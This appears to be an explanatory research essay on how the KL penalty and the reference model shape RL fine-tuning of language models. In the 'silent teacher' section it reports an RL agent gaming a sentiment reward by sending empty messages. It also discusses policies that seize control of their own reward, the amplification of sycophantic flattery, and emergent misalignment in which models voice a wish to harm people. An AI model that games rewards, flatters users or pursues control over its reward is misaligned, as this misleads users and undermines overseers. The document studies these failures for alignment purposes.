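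Gradient spikes occur in language model training, but they can have other causes. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe spikes in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes. It attributes the spikes to the K3 estimate of the KL penalty, which becomes very large when the reference model assigns a text a much higher probability than the current model does. An estimate based on the squared log ratio of the two probabilities was stable.

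Overconfidence can still block learning by preventing exploration. Suppose only one response is right, with a reward of 1, and the reference model gives it a probability of one in a million. The target gives it a probability of 2.2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. But a model that starts as a copy of the reference model would at first produce it only about once in a million attempts, so training might never find it at either value of β.

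Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, report a closer parallel to the robot results. They taught a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit sums. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", which came at steps where the model was prone to treat a number as shorter than it was. A mistake on one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the model's probability of getting them right often fell back to its starting level.

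Their remedy multiplies each token's penalty by the reference model's certainty, raised to an adjustable power. Certainty is 1 if the reference model gives all the probability to one token and 0 if it gives every token the same probability. With a power of 10, for example, a certainty of 0.99 keeps 90% of the penalty and a certainty of 0.8 keeps 11%. The model trained this way did significantly better.

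The remedy worked because the reference model was less certain at the critical tokens than elsewhere. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy doesn't address overconfidence, since the full penalty still applies where the reference model is certain and wrong. In their experiment, the reference model held back learning, but without the collapse in uncertainty that caused the problem in robots.

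### What an imitator cannot rule out

The Gaussian process spreads probability over many actions in unfamiliar states, so the reward determines which of them the policy favors. This helps only if the reward is right. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when the reward is wrong, the same spread makes the KL penalty a weak safeguard.

Ideally, the penalty would keep a model close to people whom developers trust, but the reference is a model trained to predict those people, and staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to them. Suppose the people would never take some action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1%. This is an excellent prediction, since the KL divergence from the people to the reference model is only 0.01. A new policy that always takes the action has a divergence of 4.6 from the reference model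 but an infinite divergence from the people.

A careful Bayesian imitator has to make errors of this kind in new situations, because it lacks the data to rule out everything people would never do. Simple behavior should be especially hard to rule out, since simpler explanations get more prior weight. Cohen and colleagues add that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple to describe, because "maximize this reward" is a short instruction. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the small probability that the imitator assigns to them.

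Their theorem is about an idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable explanation of its data and halves the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. They prove that once an event occurs that has never occurred before, some policy earns nearly the highest reward possible in the imitator's model of the world while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the event and the desired level of success, but not on how long the agent acts or how safely the people in the training data behaved.

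The proof takes any program that predicts people and adds an instruction to start maximizing reward once the new event occurs. The two programs make identical predictions until then, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If the instruction takes 30 bits, the imitator must still assign the switch a probability of about a billionth, and a policy that switches incurs a KL penalty of at most 20.8 nats. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extremely slowly.

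### The silent teacher

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model without fine-tuning, was the reference model and also played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

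With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each. Because empty turns are short, many of them fit into one conversation. The teacher used most of its KL budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behavior with moderate success.

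GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Lengthening the conversation without raising the KL budget didn't make silence less frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

Always doing something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations produces a divergence of about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent after a student's friendly remarks. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the model that imitates them.

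The experiment supports the claim that fine-tuning can amplify simple, unhumanlike behavior with little KL divergence from the reference model. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward, so, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't confirm that high-reward policies are simple in general. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and most developers use a reference model that has already learned from example answers. Silence might require a much larger divergence from such a model.

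The theorem proves that a policy with high reward and a small KL penalty exists, but not that training would find it. The policy in the proof searches through possible policies by brute force, which no real network could do, so a real reference model might give it far less probability than the ideal imitator does. The danger also depends on near-maximal reward being bad, for example because the agent can get it only by taking control of its own reward.

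The KL penalty for switching to a new behavior applies only once, which is still a good reason for concern about agents that work for a long time. At β = 0.1, a switch that adds 20 nats of KL divergence lowers the objective by 2. If the new behavior gains an extra 0.1 reward per step, it offsets the penalty after 20 steps, and every later step adds a net gain.

### An imitator that asks for help

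Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 50% each. The imitator then takes the first action with probability 50% and the second with probability 40%. In the remaining 10% of cases, it asks a person for help.

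If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. Any KL budget measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people, and actions the people would never take remain impossible. The method resembles taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, but it makes the prior conservative instead of the reward.

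Requests for help become rare over time, according to an earlier theorem by Cohen and others. However, the imitator is intractable to compute, and no current language model comes close to it. An ensemble of language models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might miss an important explanation. They also accept that staying this close to human behavior could limit how far a system surpasses people.

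In unfamiliar states, the pessimistic imitator defers to a person, whereas with the Gaussian process the reward determines the action. Relying on the reward suits a simulated hand because its mistakes are harmless and its reward comes from checking whether the door is open. A language model trained with a learned reward model may have neither advantage.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

A language model's prior also covers the kinds of people who might have written a text. Inferring whether a medical forum post was written by a doctor or a crank helps the model predict the next sentence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to fine-tuning. Its RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that a model fine-tuned on human feedback is still a predictor, but now predicts text as if conditioned on some fact about that text, such as that the text earns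 a high reward.

If so, the model predicts whatever kind of author best explains the reward. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training for helpfulness could make the model predict a very helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, since both fit the reward. Similarly, rewarding images that people find beautiful could make it predict someone who wants the rater's approval.

Suppose the reference model behaves like a mixture of an honest helper (90%) and a flatterer (10%). A user states a false belief. The helper corrects it and gets a reward of 0, while the flatterer agrees and gets 0.5. At β = 1, conditioning raises the flatterer's share from 10% to 15.5%. If ten such prompts all count as evidence about one author, the share reaches 94%.

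The Bayesian derivation supports only the 15.5% figure, because it gives a separate posterior for each prompt. If honesty scores higher on another prompt, the target there shifts towards honesty. The hypothesis needs the further assumption that the network learns about one author and applies what it learns to every prompt. Its distinctive prediction is therefore that training on some prompts will change behavior on unrelated ones.

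Flattery alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer, so a reward model can learn to favor agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, then explain the growth of flattery without any hidden author. If the reference model flatters with probability p, the target changes that probability by

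p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) over flattering and other responses. With the numbers above, this gives the same increase of 5.5 percentage points.

A good prior can help because the factor p · (1 − p) is small when the reference model rarely flatters. If the reference model flatters 0.1% of the time, the target at β = 1 raises this to just 0.16%. Shapira and colleagues say that a confident reference model effectively eliminates the amplification, but a low temperature can undo this protection. At β = 0.05, the same reward gap raises the probability of flattery from 0.1% to 96%.

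Hubinger and colleagues considered their hypothesis plausible but uncertain. It could fail if training kept the parts of the model that predict goal-directed people, used them directly to earn reward, and discarded the rest. It could also fail if an agent that has a simple goal and works out what earns reward were easier for the network to represent than a detailed description of the right author. They expected a KL penalty to make the hypothesis more likely to hold. They also suggested setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that the output has some property, which would at least make clear what the model is conditioning on.

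### Evidence since 2025

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects evidence for the related view that later training mostly selects and refines a character the model learned to simulate in pretraining. The strongest evidence is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. The link makes sense if the training data is evidence about whoever wrote it, because someone who secretly inserts security holes is more likely to be malicious.

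If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. This supports the explanation above, because writing insecure code on request is weak evidence about the author's character.

Studies of the networks' internal activity also support this. Marks and colleagues describe a feature (a pattern of internal activity) in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment and also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early checkpoints of Olmo 3 and found that these directions still changed the behavior of the fully trained model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a model shows a persona on prompts like its training data often predicts the rate on other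 prompts.

Much of this evidence comes from models trained to imitate examples, with no reward or KL penalty. It shows that training can work like an update about an author, but it doesn't show that KL-regularized fine-tuning works this way. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers respond less to prompts that assign them a persona than models trained by imitation do. Such training may weaken a model's ability to simulate characters, or it may make the model settle on one character so firmly that a prompt can't change it.

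Other findings count against a strict version of the hypothesis. Fine-tuned models contain some features that their pretrained versions lack, although one analysis put their share below 1%. Marks and colleagues also describe small models that seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. They think the claim that fine-tuning is simply conditioning is somewhat too strong.

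In their most interesting counterexample, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favored results that led to the tasks it preferred, while its pretrained version stayed near 50%.

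A model that had updated only on the assistant's character would have no reason to change its prediction of how a user's coin lands. Exact conditioning on the whole conversation going well would change that prediction. The result therefore looks like the optimism bias, although Marks and colleagues offer other explanations, such as the assistant's traits carrying over into everything the model writes.

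The hypothesis also depends on whether the reference model acts as a prior during training. Faulty code can leave the KL penalty with no effect, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Even with correct code, when the penalty weight β is low, the prior matters mainly for responses the model is very unlikely to sample and for answers with equal reward, whose relative odds stay the same as under the reference model. Resetting the reference model during training replaces the prior itself.

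Developers can also improve the prior before fine-tuning begins. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining data. Descriptions of good behavior made the fine-tuned model behave better, and descriptions of bad behavior made it behave worse.
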